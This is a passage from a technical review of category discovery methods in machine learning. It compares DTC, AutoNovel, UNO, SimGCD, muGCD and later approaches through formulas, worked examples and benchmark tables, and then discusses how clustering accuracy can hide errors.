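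DTC has the same kind of feedback loop as pseudo-labeling because its target contains no outside evidence about which group is right. Gradual sharpening lets the representation change before the assignments become firm. Han and colleagues point out that minimizing the k-means distance directly would immediately collapse every representation onto its nearest center.

On CIFAR-10, with five known and five novel classes, k-means reached 65.5% accuracy and basic DTC reached 74.9%. Adding a loss that penalized different predictions for two altered copies of the same image raised DTC's accuracy to 87.5%. This loss contributed more than the clustering procedure on CIFAR-10, but it lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-100. The DTC paper's main figures use the best of four variants for each dataset, so they slightly overstate the method's performance. Some of the remaining errors reflected the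 image background, such as trucks parked by the sea being grouped with ships.

DTC depends more on the number of classes, K, than KCL and MCL do, because K sets both the number of centers and the size of the representation. The same paper proposes a way to estimate K, which a later section covers. The denominator also favors groups of similar size but does not enforce them. Most importantly, DTC works only if the features the network learned from the known classes also separate the novel ones.

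### AutoNovel

A network trained only on known classes may discard features that do not help tell those classes apart. If leaf shape is enough to separate three known ferns, the network may not learn to represent stem texture, which might separate two new ones. *AutoNovel* (Han, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021; method first published in 2020) therefore begins with self-supervised learning on all the images, known and novel. It rotates each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to predict the rotation. It then uses the labels to adjust only the last block of layers.

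AutoNovel returns to pair verdicts but takes them directly from the representation. It finds the five largest numbers in each image's vector and notes their positions. If the two sets of positions coincide, in any order, the pair counts as "same". Here is a smaller example that uses the top two of five positions:

- Sheet 1: (0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.0)
- Sheet 2: (0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2)

The two largest numbers on both sheets are in positions 1 and 3, though in opposite order, so the result is "same". If the second number on sheet 2 rose from 0.4 to 0.6, that sheet's top positions would be 3 and 2 and the result would change to "different", although the cosine similarity would only fall from 0.88 to 0.82.

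These verdicts go into the MCL loss, which trains a set of outputs for the novel classes, while the network continues to train on the labeled images to preserve its accuracy on the known classes. The verdicts change as the representation changes, which can make training unstable, so the method adds a consistency loss like the one in DTC. Without this loss, accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 82.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 90.4% and half a point for the full method.

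The researchers removed other components in turn to see how much each contributed. These are clustering accuracies on the novel classes, in percent.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.4 | 73.2 | 95.0 |
| Without self-supervised start | 89.4 | 67.4 | 72.9 |
| Without the loss on labeled images | 84.7 | 58.4 | 59.7 |
| Without the pair loss | 26.2 | 6.6 | 24.5 |

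The ranking rule matters less than its prominence in the paper suggests. When Han and colleagues replaced it with a well-chosen threshold on cosine similarity, they got practically the same results (90.1%, 73.3% and 95.0%). However, the best threshold differed between datasets, while using the top five positions worked for all of them. This gives the ranking rule a practical advantage, since a real pool has no labels for tuning a threshold.

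The benefit of self-supervision also depends on the labeled set. On Omniglot and ImageNet, which have hundreds of known classes, it brought no obvious gain and the researchers left it out. The known classes there were varied enough for the model to learn a good representation from them alone.

The last layers of the network carry information about the known classes to the novel ones, because they determine which positions in the vector become large. AutoNovel therefore assumes that the novel classes look somewhat like the known ones. When the researchers started from a network trained on ImageNet photographs instead, accuracy on the house numbers in SVHN dropped from 95.0% to 40.2%. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 73.2% to 87.1%, but that is hardly a fair test of discovery, because ImageNet's labels cover many of the same kinds of animals and objects. AutoNovel also must be given the number of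 novel classes, because it has one output for each. The pair loss doesn't require these classes to be the same size.

### UNO and balanced pseudo-labels

AutoNovel combines three losses, and the weight of the consistency loss ranged from 5 to 100 across datasets. In its basic form, it keeps separate outputs for known and novel classes, so it isn't trained to choose between a known class and a novel one. *A Unified Objective for Novel Class Discovery* (Fini, Sangineto and colleagues, 2021) introduced UNO, which trains a single classifier for all classes using only the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

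With three known ferns and two novel ones, the softmax covers five scores. A labeled sheet of fern A has the target (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). An unlabeled sheet might have the target (0, 0, 0, 0.7, 0.3), where the last two numbers are its pseudo-label. The three zeros are correct because the unlabeled pool contains no known classes, and they teach the model not to assign novel sheets to known classes. UNO makes two altered copies of each image and trains the prediction for each copy on the pseudo-label of the other.

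Using the model's own predictions as pseudo-labels could fail completely. If the model gave every image the same scores, the targets would match the predictions and it would learn nothing. UNO prevents this by requiring the pseudo-labels in each batch to be spread evenly over the novel classes. It looks for the assignment Y that maximizes

Σ_ik Y_ik L_ik + ε H(Y)

L_ik is the score of image i for group k, and H is the entropy, which keeps the assignments soft. Each image's assignments must add up to 1, and each group must receive the same total. This is an optimal transport problem, in which fixed amounts must be moved from sources to destinations with the best overall score. The Sinkhorn–Knopp procedure solves it by dividing the scores by ε, exponentiating them, and then alternately rescaling each group's and each image's assignments until both sets of totals are correct.

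In an example with four sheets and two groups, each group must receive a total of 2. The second column shows each sheet's two exponentiated scores, rescaled to add up to 1.

| Sheet | Start | After iteration 1 | After iteration 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.73 / 0.27 |
| B | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.57 / 0.43 | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| C | 0.70 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.41 / 0.59 |
| D | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.31 / 0.69 |
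| Total | 3.00 / 1.00 | 2.09 / 1.91 | 2.01 / 1.99 |

At the start, the model gives group 1 the higher number for every sheet. The first iteration multiplies group 1's numbers by 2/3 and group 2's by 2, so sheet A's numbers become 0.60 and 0.20. Dividing them by their sum, 0.80, gives 0.75 and 0.25. The second iteration repeats these steps with the new group totals, and UNO stops after three iterations.

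The sheets keep their order, with A still the most typical of group 1, but the boundary now runs through the middle of the batch. This is correct if each species has two sheets. If A, B and C are one species and D is the other, the balancing moved C from the correct group to the wrong one.

The standard benchmarks don't reveal this risk because their classes are equal or nearly equal in size. The table gives the clustering accuracies, in percent, that Fini and colleagues reported for novel classes. The header gives the numbers of known and novel classes. For the CIFAR results, every method except UNO began with self-supervised pretraining.

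| Method | CIFAR-10 (5/5) | CIFAR-100 (80/20) | CIFAR-100 (50/50) | ImageNet (882/30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 72.5 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 71.9 |
| KCL | 72.3 | 42.1 | – | 73.8 |
| MCL | 70.9 | 21.5 | – | 74.4 |
| DTC | 88.7 | 67.3 | 35.9 | 78.3 |
| AutoNovel | 90.4 | 73.2 | 39.2 | 82.5 |
| UNO | 96.1 | 84.5 | 52.8 | 89.2 |

Every method that could be compared did much worse with 50 novel classes than with 20, and Fini and colleagues concluded that none was ready for practical use.

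These scores come from a test in which the model chooses only among the novel classes. In a harder test, it chooses among all the classes. Replacing the joint classifier with separate losses for known and novel classes lowered accuracy in this test on CIFAR-10 from 93.5% to 48.5% for the known classes and from 93.3% to 83.3% for the novel ones. The researchers also tested UNO without its additional, finer groupings and without strong image alterations. They did not report a version without balancing in that comparison, so it is unclear how much the equal totals contributed.

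In UNO, the known classes influence the novel ones through the softmax, where they compete, and through the shared representation, which the researchers first train on the labeled data. UNO makes more assumptions than earlier methods, since it requires that the number of novel classes is known, that these classes are similar in size, and that the unlabeled pool contains no known classes.

### The same components in 2025 and 2026

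Later methods kept both the pair loss from MCL and the classifier with slots for novel classes. In their survey of category discovery, He and colleagues list 22 methods for pools that contain only novel classes. Fourteen assign images to classes with a trained classifier, and most of the others use some form of k-means. The survey also finds that large pretrained networks help. Using them continues AutoNovel's move away from representations trained only on known classes.

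*Explainable Novel Category Discovery in Semantic Concept Space* (Uddin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents xNCD, a method that keeps nearly all of UNO's design, including the joint classifier, the exchange of pseudo-labels between two copies, the Sinkhorn–Knopp balancing and a given number of classes. Unlike UNO, xNCD first converts the representation into scores for named concepts such as "furry" or "four-legged", so that people can inspect what defines each group. The concept scores come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Overall accuracy was 92.6% on CIFAR-10, where UNO had 93.4%, and 76.5% on CIFAR-100, where UNO had 73.2%. The gain on CIFAR-100 does not show that concepts make better groups, because CLIP supplies knowledge that UNO did not have, possibly including knowledge of the "novel" classes.

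The assumption of equal sizes has changed the most. *Long-Tailed Learning for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) keeps Sinkhorn–Knopp but replaces the equal totals with class frequencies estimated by clustering and adjusted during training. With totals of 3 and 1 in the example above, the procedure would leave the predictions unchanged, so sheet C would stay in its group. An earlier method, NCDLR, relaxes the requirement on the totals instead.

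The totals matter even if the representation is good, as research on a related task shows. *Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* (Khodabandeh Yalabadi, Dehghani Amirabad and colleagues, 2026) examines label transfer between two datasets in which the same classes occur at different frequencies. A class that was rare in the first dataset had too little capacity for its examples in the second, even when the classes were well separated. The excess examples went mainly to classes with spare capacity, not to similar ones, and the wrong labels had high apparent confidence. Matching the totals to the second dataset's real composition improved the results substantially, but in discovery nobody knows that composition in advance.

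Sinkhorn–Knopp also did well in *PHOEBI* (2026), a benchmark of microscope images of bacteria in which one species at a time was novel. It scored higher than the more elaborate classifier from UNO, and half of the images containing the novel species matched the new prototype better than any known one. However, the researchers specified that there was exactly one new group. With a single group there is nothing to balance, so the procedure pools all the test images into one prototype. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of knowing the number of classes than for the value of balanced assignment.

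Most recent work, including the medical imaging paper *MedXplore* (2026), uses pools that mix known and novel classes. UNO must be modified to handle these pools, because the zeros in its targets would push an unlabeled sheet of fern A out of its correct slot. When Vaze and colleagues adapted UNO as a baseline for mixed pools, they let it assign pseudo-labels from any known or novel class.

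## How a model learns known and novel classes from one mixed pool

The adapted version of UNO can run on a mixed pool, but it again starts to assign novel images to known classes. Vaze and colleagues (2022) tested it on CIFAR-100, with 80 known classes and 20 novel ones. It scored 80.6% on the known classes and 47.2% on the novel ones, while a similarly adapted AutoNovel scored 77.6% and 19.3%. Wen and colleagues sorted the adapted UNO's errors by type and found that it often put novel images into known classes.

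### Why known classes form first

Known classes have correct labels from the first training step, while novel classes have only pseudo-labels, which come from a model that has not learned those classes yet.

Suppose a classifier has prototypes for three known ferns and two novel species, and a moss appears early in training. The fern prototypes have already moved toward real plants, so their cosine similarities to the moss might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The two novel prototypes still point in random directions. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to everything else, so their similarities might be 0.02 and −0.03. With a temperature of 0.1, the softmax gives fern A a probability of 0.83 and the two novel species a combined 0.01. Training on this prediction starts the same feedback loop as ordinary pseudo-labeling.

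Accuracy during training fits this account. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on the known classes peaked early and then slowly declined while accuracy on the novel classes rose. Vaze and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained the adapted UNO and AutoNovel for longer. They chose when to stop training based on accuracy on a validation set, which gave the best overall results. But the set contained only known classes, so this choice may have favored those classes.

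Zheng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in Gradient Entanglement*, measured the drift inside the representation. They identified the main directions of the labeled images' representations, then computed what share of the novel images' squared vector length lies in those directions. For SimGCD, a method described below, this share rose sharply early in training and then stayed high. Over the first 200 steps it averaged 0.65 on CUB (photographs of 200 bird species, half of them known), 0.81 on Stanford Cars and 0.86 on FGVC-Aircraft. Some overlap is unavoidable because the novel bird species have beaks and wings too, so the early rise is better evidence of drift than the size of the share.

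### ORCA

Cao, Brbić and Leskovec designed ORCA (2022) to hold the known classes back until the novel ones have formed. He and colleagues describe it in their survey as adjusting the decision margins to the model's uncertainty. For a labeled image of class y, the loss is

−log [ e^(s(c_y + λū)) / (e^(s(c_y + λū)) + Σ_{j≠y} e^(s·c_j)) ]

c_j is the cosine similarity between the image and prototype j, and s is a scaling factor. ū is the average, over the unlabeled images, of one minus the highest predicted probability, and λ sets its weight. Without λū, this would be the ordinary cross-entropy. The extra term is a margin that raises the score of the correct class during training.

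For example, a labeled sheet of fern A might have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 to the three ferns. With s = 10 and no margin, its loss is 0.55. If λ is 1 and the average uncertainty is 0.3, the loss falls to 0.04, so the sheet hardly changes the network. The known classes then remain loose clusters, much like the novel ones. When the uncertainty falls to 0.05, the same similarities give a loss of 0.37, and the labels regain most of their usual effect on training.

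The margin only slows the learning of known classes, so ORCA needs other losses to form the novel ones. It treats each unlabeled image and its nearest neighbor in the batch as a "same" pair and applies the pair loss from MCL. It also penalizes the model if its average prediction differs from an even spread over the classes.

Wen and colleagues tested ORCA with the same pretrained network as the competing methods. On CIFAR-100 it scored 77.4% on known classes and 52.0% on novel ones. That was five points better than the adapted UNO on novel classes and three points worse on known ones. NACH, another method from 2022, is also designed to make the model learn known and novel classes at the same pace.

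### Contrastive training followed by k-means

Vaze and colleagues (2022) dropped the trained classifier. A classifier is prone to overfitting to the known classes because it starts from scratch and receives correct labels only for them. Instead, they fine-tuned the last block of the pretrained vision transformer mentioned earlier (a ViT-B/16 trained with a method called DINO) and then clustered its representations.

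The fine-tuning uses two contrastive losses. For image i, with z_i and z_i′ as the representations of two altered copies, the self-supervised loss is

L_i^u = −log [ exp(z_i·z_i′/τ) / Σ_{n≠i} exp(z_i·z_n/τ) ]

It falls when the two copies move together and the other images in the batch move away. The supervised loss replaces the second copy with other images of the same class, and averages over the set N(i) of these images:

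L_i^s = −(1/|N(i)|) Σ_{q∈N(i)} log [ exp(z_i·z_q/τ) / Σ_{n≠i} exp(z_i·z_n/τ) ]

The total loss is (1 − λ) Σ L_i^u + λ Σ L_i^s, with λ = 0.35. The first sum covers all images, and the second covers only the labeled ones.

The clustering step is a modified k-means. It places one starting center at the average of each known class's labeled images and picks the remaining centers from the unlabeled images. In every round, a labeled sheet of fern A stays with fern A's center even if another center is closer, while each unlabeled sheet goes to the nearest center. The labeled sheets keep the known clusters in place, and the remaining centers can move toward the mosses.

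Vaze and colleagues added these components step by step. The table gives clustering accuracy on CIFAR-100, in percent.

| Version | All | Known | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, ordinary k-means | 52.0 | 52.2 | 50.8 |
| With the self-supervised loss only | 54.6 | 54.1 | 53.7 |
| With the supervised loss only | 60.5 | 72.2 | 35.0 |
| With both losses | 71.1 | 78.3 | 56.6 |
| With both losses and labeled points held fixed | 73.0 | 76.2 | 66.5 |

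Training on the labels alone raised accuracy on known classes by 20 points and lowered it on novel classes by 16. This version had no classifier that could have favored the known classes, so the damage must have been in the representation. The supervised loss rewards the network for separating known classes from one another, and the network can discard whatever else distinguishes the images. The self-supervised loss requires the network to keep every image distinct from the others, which probably explains why adding it restored accuracy on novel classes.

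The full method beat the adapted UNO by 19 points on the novel classes of CIFAR-100, but its clustering step is slow on large pools. It took 2.5 hours to assign the unlabeled images of Herbarium19 to classes, compared with 3.5 minutes for the classifier that Wen and colleagues later developed.

### SimGCD

Wen and colleagues blamed the failure of earlier classifiers on bad pseudo-labels. When they supplied true labels for all the images, training the classifier and the representation together helped on both known and novel classes. With UNO's pseudo-labels, the same joint training sharply lowered accuracy on known classes. Their method, SimGCD, therefore keeps the two contrastive losses from the 2022 baseline and adds a classifier trained on better pseudo-labels. Many later methods build on SimGCD, including *MedXplore*.

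SimGCD gets its pseudo-labels by self-distillation, which means that the model learns from its own predictions. It makes two altered copies of each image and trains the prediction for one copy on a sharpened prediction for the other. The losses for the classifier are

L_cls^u = (1/|B|) Σ_{i∈B} ℓ(q_i′, p_i) − ε H(p̄)

L_cls^s = (1/|B_l|) Σ_{i∈B_l} ℓ(y_i, p_i)

B is the batch, B_l is its labeled part, ℓ is the cross-entropy, and H is the entropy. p_i is the prediction for one copy, q_i′ is the pseudo-label from the other copy, and y_i is the true label. p̄ is the average prediction over the batch, and ε weights the entropy term. The classifier's total loss is (1 − λ)L_cls^u + λL_cls^s, again with λ = 0.35.

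SimGCD sharpens pseudo-labels by using a lower temperature for them than for predictions. Predictions use a temperature of 0.1, at which cosine similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 give a top probability of 0.67. The temperature for pseudo-labels starts at 0.07, which gives 0.77 for the same similarities, and falls over the first 30 epochs to 0.04, which gives 0.92. The pseudo-labels are therefore softer at the beginning, when they are least reliable.

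Sharpening alone would strengthen the model's early guesses, including the guess that a moss is fern A. The entropy term counters this by rewarding the model for spreading its predictions over all the classes. Suppose a batch has four sheets and the classifier has two slots. If the model gives all four sheets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is also 0.9 and 0.1, with an entropy of 0.33. If it reverses the probabilities for two of the sheets, the average is 0.5 and 0.5, and the entropy rises to 0.69. The model is equally confident about each sheet in both cases, but the reward is larger in the second.

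UNO also spreads its pseudo-labels across classes, but it forces every class to have the same total. SimGCD only rewards an even spread, so its other losses can outweigh that reward when the classes differ in size.

Wen and colleagues converted the 2022 baseline into SimGCD step by step. Adding a classifier trained with UNO's pseudo-labels generally improved accuracy on known classes but sharply reduced it on novel ones. A later step replaced those pseudo-labels with self-distillation, which raised accuracy on novel classes by 26 points on CIFAR-100 and 13 on CUB. Letting the classifier's losses change the representation added about 15 more points on CIFAR-100.

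The table compares the methods with a DINO-pretrained ViT-B/16. Each cell gives clustering accuracy on known and then novel classes, in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Herbarium19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted UNO | 80.6 / 47.2 | 49.0 / 28.1 | 53.7 / 14.7 |
| ORCA | 77.4 / 52.0 | 45.6 / 30.2 | 30.9 / 15.5 |
| 2022 baseline | 76.2 / 66.5 | 56.6 / 48.7 | 51.0 / 27.0 |
| SimGCD | 81.2 / 77.8 | 65.6 / 57.7 | 58.0 / 36.4 |

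SimGCD nearly closed the accuracy gap between known and novel classes on CIFAR-100. On Herbarium19, where some species have far more images than others, the gap was still more than 20 points.

### muGCD and the collapse of novel prototypes

In SimGCD, the network that produces a pseudo-label is the same one that trains on it, so a bad update immediately affects the next pseudo-labels. Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023), in *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, separated the two roles. Their method, muGCD, trains a student network on pseudo-labels from a teacher network with the same architecture. The teacher's weights θ_T follow the student's weights θ_S slowly:

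θ_T ← ωθ_T + (1 − ω)θ_S

ω rises from 0.7 to 0.999 during training. At first, each update moves the teacher 30% of the way toward the student, which is useful while the classifier is still close to random. By the end it moves only 0.1% of the way, so errors in a single batch have little effect on the pseudo-labels.

muGCD first trains the representation with the contrastive losses of the 2022 baseline. It then adds a classifier and trains it with SimGCD's cross-entropy losses and spreading term. The student receives heavily altered images and the teacher lightly altered ones, as in *FixMatch*. The researchers removed or changed one component at a time and measured accuracy on CUB, in percent.

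| Version | All | Known | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.7 | 68.0 | 64.6 |
| Teacher identical to the student (ω = 0) | 62.7 | 66.4 | 60.9 |
| No contrastive training beforehand | 61.7 | 66.2 | 59.6 |
| No heavier alterations for the student | 58.1 | 72.5 | 50.9 |
| No normalized prototypes | 54.9 | 64.2 | 50.3 |
| No spreading term | 42.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| Teacher never changes (ω = 1) | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

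The slow teacher contributed three points. The spreading term and the normalized prototypes, both of which SimGCD already had, mattered far more. To find out why, Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman looked at the lengths of the prototypes. A classifier without normalization computes the score (or logit) for class m as

l_m = |w_m| |Φ| cos α_m

Φ is the image's representation, w_m is the prototype for class m, and α_m is the angle between them. Because |Φ| is the same for every class, the predicted class depends on the prototype's length as well as its direction.

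Suppose a moss has a representation of length 1. A novel prototype has a cosine of 0.9 with it and a length of 0.5, while fern A's prototype has a cosine of 0.4 and a length of 1.5. The novel class scores 0.45 and fern A scores 0.60, so the classifier classifies the moss as fern A. Even a perfectly aligned novel prototype of that length would score only 0.50. Normalization sets both prototypes' lengths to 1, and the novel class then scores higher, at 0.9 to fern A's 0.4.

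The measured lengths followed this pattern, with the prototypes of novel classes becoming much shorter than those of known classes when normalization was removed. When the researchers also removed the spreading term, the known prototypes grew much longer, and the classifier assigned no images to novel classes. The accuracies of 54.9% and 42.0% in the table come from removing one safeguard at a time, so neither represents this complete collapse. Clustering accuracy also understates a collapse, because a known class's slot can be matched to a novel class, and the novel images assigned to that slot then count as correct.

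The cross-entropy loss probably drives the shrinking. Its gradient for prototype w_m is (p_m − q_m)Φ, where p_m is the predicted probability of class m, q_m is the target, and Φ is the image's representation. The target for a novel class is zero on every labeled image, so each labeled image pushes all the novel prototypes away from its representation. Pseudo-labels push a novel prototype toward an image only if the target exceeds the current prediction. With sharpened targets, this happens mostly on images for which the novel class is already among the most probable, and there are few of these early in training.

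A slot can stay empty even with both safeguards. In one run on Clevr-4, the same paper's set of computer-generated scenes, muGCD assigned no images to the prototype for star-shaped objects, although the stars formed a clean cluster. The prototype for gears lay between the gears and the stars. Starting the prototypes at k-means centers almost completely fixed this case, but the problem could still recur in other runs.

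### Reducing the pull of the known classes

Several recent methods are meant to stop known classes from shaping the representation at the expense of novel ones. Zheng and colleagues' add-on, EAGC, does this by changing the gradients, the directions in which training moves the representations. It first trains a reference network on the labeled images alone. During the main training, it pulls the representations of labeled images toward the reference network's, which protects the known classes from noisy pseudo-labels.

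For unlabeled images, EAGC weakens the part of the gradient that lies along the known classes' main directions. It weakens this part more for images that seem novel, using the weight

τ_i = 1 − E(z_i) / Ē

E(z_i) is the share of the representation's squared length in those directions, and Ē is the average share for labeled images. If the average is 0.8 and a moss image has a share of 0.6, its weight is 0.25. EAGC multiplies this weight by 0.5, so it removes about an eighth of the gradient along the known directions. An unlabeled fern image with a share of 0.8 keeps its whole gradient.

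EAGC improved accuracy by an average of 3.2 points overall and 4.3 points on novel classes across four methods and five datasets. It raised SimGCD's accuracy on CUB from 60.3% to 66.5%. The largest gain was for SelEx, a 2024 method that clusters images at several levels of detail, whose accuracy on the same dataset rose from 73.6% to 83.2%.

The explanation fits SimGCD better than SelEx. Zheng and colleagues measured how far the unlabeled data turned the overall gradient away from the gradient that labels alone would produce, on a scale from 0 to 2. On CUB, the figure was 0.27 for SimGCD and 0.0005 for SelEx, so SelEx had almost no interference to correct. Pulling labeled images toward the reference network still raised SelEx's accuracy to 81.7% without the other component. Perhaps the reference network provides features that also suit novel species.

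Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *When Recognition Meets Discovery*, ranked the directions of a trained SimGCD model's representation by how much the images varied along them. On CIFAR-100, keeping only the directions with the most variation raised accuracy on known classes by 2.9 points but lowered it on novel classes by 24.7. Dropping those directions and keeping the rest raised accuracy on novel classes by 4.1 points and had only a mild effect on known classes. On FGVC-Aircraft, however, dropping them lowered accuracy on known classes by 37.4 points.

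Their method therefore applies the supervised contrastive loss to the leading directions and the self-supervised loss to the others. It also uses similarities to the known classes to group images that appear novel. Together these changes raised SimGCD's accuracy on CUB from 60.3% to 66.1%. But when the researchers swapped the two losses, overall accuracy fell only to 65.5%, and accuracy on novel classes rose from 60.9% to 63.2%. Dividing the directions seems to help, but the experiment gives little support for the idea that the remaining directions are the right place to discover novel classes.

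Resemblance to known classes can also help a model learn novel ones. In *Relational Retrieval*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe each unlabeled image by its similarities to all the known prototypes. Two sheets of the same moss might both have similarities of about 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 to the three ferns, while another moss has 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. If two images look alike and both seem novel, the training loss makes their lists of similarities more alike. Without this loss, the method's accuracy on the novel species in CUB fell from 64.8% to 61.5%.

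### Fixed class geometry

Prototypes that never move cannot shrink. Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Supervised-Unsupervised Alignment for Generalized Category Discovery*, fix them before training in an arrangement called a simplex equiangular tight frame. All K prototypes have length 1, and any two of them satisfy

p_k · p_j = −1 / (K − 1)

With five classes, the cosine between every pair is −0.25. This is the greatest separation all pairs can have at once, and it is the same for known and novel classes. The design is based on neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier on balanced data to arrange its classes this way on its own.

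The network then moves the images toward the prototypes. At regular intervals, the method clusters all the images into K groups and links each group to a prototype. It pulls the images nearest each group's center toward that prototype, and pulls labeled images toward the prototype for their class. Because clustering numbers its groups arbitrarily, the same moss might be group 4 in one round and group 5 in the next, so the method matches each new set of groups with the previous one before continuing.

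Han and colleagues report strong results on six benchmarks, with the clearest gains on novel classes. The geometry does not reflect how similar the classes really are, so the prototypes of two closely related ferns are as far apart as those of a fern and a moss. It also requires a value for K before training begins.

*ProtoGCD* (2025) leaves the prototypes free to move but makes each one define a probability distribution over representations. An additional loss keeps the classes apart. *CoGe-GCD* (2026) adds a module that describes images using a small vocabulary of reusable parts, which may also occur in novel classes.

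### Text, language models and changes of domain

Images of closely related classes can be hard to tell apart by appearance alone. *GET* (2024) identifies this as a weakness of SimGCD and uses CLIP to add information from text. Unlabeled images have no class names for CLIP's text encoder, so *GET* generates a substitute text representation from each image. He et al. list other methods that retrieve matching descriptions from a large collection of text or use a language model such as GPT-3. As with xNCD, this outside knowledge may include the "novel" classes.

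For text data, a language model can judge directly which examples belong together. Loop (An and colleagues, 2024) selects sentences that the current model has probably put in the wrong cluster, then asks a large language model which of several similar sentences belongs to the same category as each one. Contrastive training pulls each matched pair together. KCL used a network trained on known classes to make the same judgment, but a language model can draw on much broader knowledge. It can also suggest names for the new clusters.

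Most of the methods above assume that labeled and unlabeled data differ only in their classes. If the labeled images show pressed ferns and the unlabeled images show plants photographed outdoors, a model might treat "photographed outdoors" as a new class. Wang, Hu and Han (2026) propose three methods for this situation in *Generalized Category Discovery under Domain Shifts*. HiLo learns separate features for an image's domain and its class, and trains them to share as little information as possible. HLPrompt adds a way to suppress the background, and VLPrompt applies similar principles to models trained on images and text. The researchers report consistent improvements on artificially corrupted images and on real images from several domains.

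### Current results

The table gives clustering accuracy in percent, first over all classes, then over novel classes alone. Every method uses a DINO-pretrained ViT-B/16. DebGCD (2025) extends SimGCD with a detector for novel images and a second classifier to reduce the bias toward known classes. "Split representation" is the method of Liu and colleagues, and RPC is that of Xu and colleagues. The scores follow the standard protocol, and a later section covers corrections to it.

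| Method | CUB | Stanford Cars | FGVC-Aircraft | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimGCD | 60.3 / 57.7 | 53.8 / 45.0 | 54.2 / 51.8 | 80.1 / 77.8 | 83.0 / 77.9 |
| ProtoGCD | 63.2 / 60.5 | 53.8 / 44.2 | 56.8 / 53.9 | 81.9 / 80.0 | 84.0 / 79.9 |
| DebGCD | 66.3 / 63.5 | 65.3 / 57.4 | 61.7 / 60.6 | 83.0 / 79.9 | 85.9 / 81.6 |
| DebGCD, split representation | 67.4 / 63.8 | 65.5 / 57.8 | 62.0 / 60.7 | 83.7 / 80.3 | 85.9 / 81.7 |
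| RPC | 67.1 / 64.8 | 65.5 / 57.8 | 62.1 / 61.0 | 83.8 / 81.0 | 86.2 / 82.1 |
| SelEx with EAGC | 83.2 / 87.9 | 65.7 / 57.0 | 65.7 / 65.7 | 79.3 / 69.7 | 89.8 / 86.5 |

SelEx with EAGC is far ahead on CUB and leads on ImageNet-100, but it does worse than SimGCD on CIFAR-100, where adding EAGC lowered SelEx's accuracy from 82.3% to 79.3%. Many of the other differences between the 2025 and 2026 methods are below one point, which is too small to rank them.

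Progress on Herbarium19 has been much slower. SimGCD scored 44.0% over all species, while DebGCD with the split representation scored 46.2% overall and 39.0% on the novel species.

A better pretrained network can matter more than a better discovery method. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, learned from 142 million images. Ordinary k-means scored 67.6% on CUB with DINOv2's representations, compared with 34.3% with DINO's, beating even the full muGCD method with DINO. On FGVC-Aircraft, the same change raised k-means only from 16.0% to 18.9%, so most of the accuracy there still had to come from a discovery method. With DINOv2, SelEx with EAGC reaches 89.4% on CUB, 85.3% on Stanford Cars and 84.9% on FGVC-Aircraft. However, *Sharpness-aware Dynamic Anchor Selection for Generalized Category Discovery* (2025) points out that pretraining also biases a network toward certain visual patterns before it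 receives any of the labels.

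## How discovered categories are scored and what the score hides

The accuracies in the tables so far depend on the evaluator's pairing of groups with classes, which hides thousands of wrong predictions on some datasets. They also rest on the assumption that the "novel" classes were new to the model, but many pretrained networks had processed images of those classes before discovery began.

### From two pairings to one

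Early evaluations of novel class discovery matched the model's unnamed groups to true classes twice, once for images of known classes and once for images of novel ones. Vaze and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that this allowed one group to count as correct for two classes. Suppose a model puts all 40 images of a known fern and all 40 images of a novel moss into one group. The evaluator matches the group to the fern when scoring known classes and to the moss when scoring novel ones. Both plants score 100%, although the model cannot tell them apart.

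Vaze and colleagues used a single pairing of groups with classes, so each group can stand for only one class. If a group contains equal numbers of fern and moss herbarium sheets, half of them count as wrong. Pairing suits clustering methods because they number their groups arbitrarily. Later classifiers such as SimGCD kept the single pairing, so their results can be compared with earlier ones.

Holding the labeled images fixed during k-means slightly lowered accuracy on the known classes of CIFAR-100. The researchers suspected that the Hungarian algorithm, which matched groups to known and novel classes in a single pairing, had given some clean groups to novel classes because this raised total accuracy. With separate pairings for known and novel classes, holding the labeled images fixed improved accuracy on both.

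### Known slots under new names

Training labels teach a classifier to use a particular output for fern A, but the single pairing of outputs with classes used in scoring can still match that output to a different class. Wang and colleagues call this semantic mismapping and illustrate it with one known and one novel class.

| | Images of the known class | Images of the novel class |
|---|---|---|
| Known slot | 7 | 46 |
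| Novel slot | 44 | 5 |

If both slots keep their meanings, 7 + 5 = 12 images are correct. The Hungarian algorithm swaps the meanings because 46 + 44 = 90 images then appear correct, though all 90 are errors. In the herbarium, the model would have labeled 46 mosses as fern A for the botanist, and they would have been scored as correctly discovered moss.

A reassignment can also involve more than two classes. For example, fern A's slot might go to a moss, the moss's slot to fern B, and fern B's slot to fern A. Wang and colleagues compute a margin for every such cycle of k classes:

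m = Σ_i [C(y_i, s_i) − C(y_{i+1}, s_i)]

s_i is the slot that originally stands for class y_i, and C(y, s) is the number of images of class y in slot s. The cycle reassigns each slot to the next class, and the last slot to the first class. The margin is thus the number of correct predictions lost minus the number apparently gained. In the example it is (7 − 46) + (5 − 44) = −78, the difference between 12 and 90.

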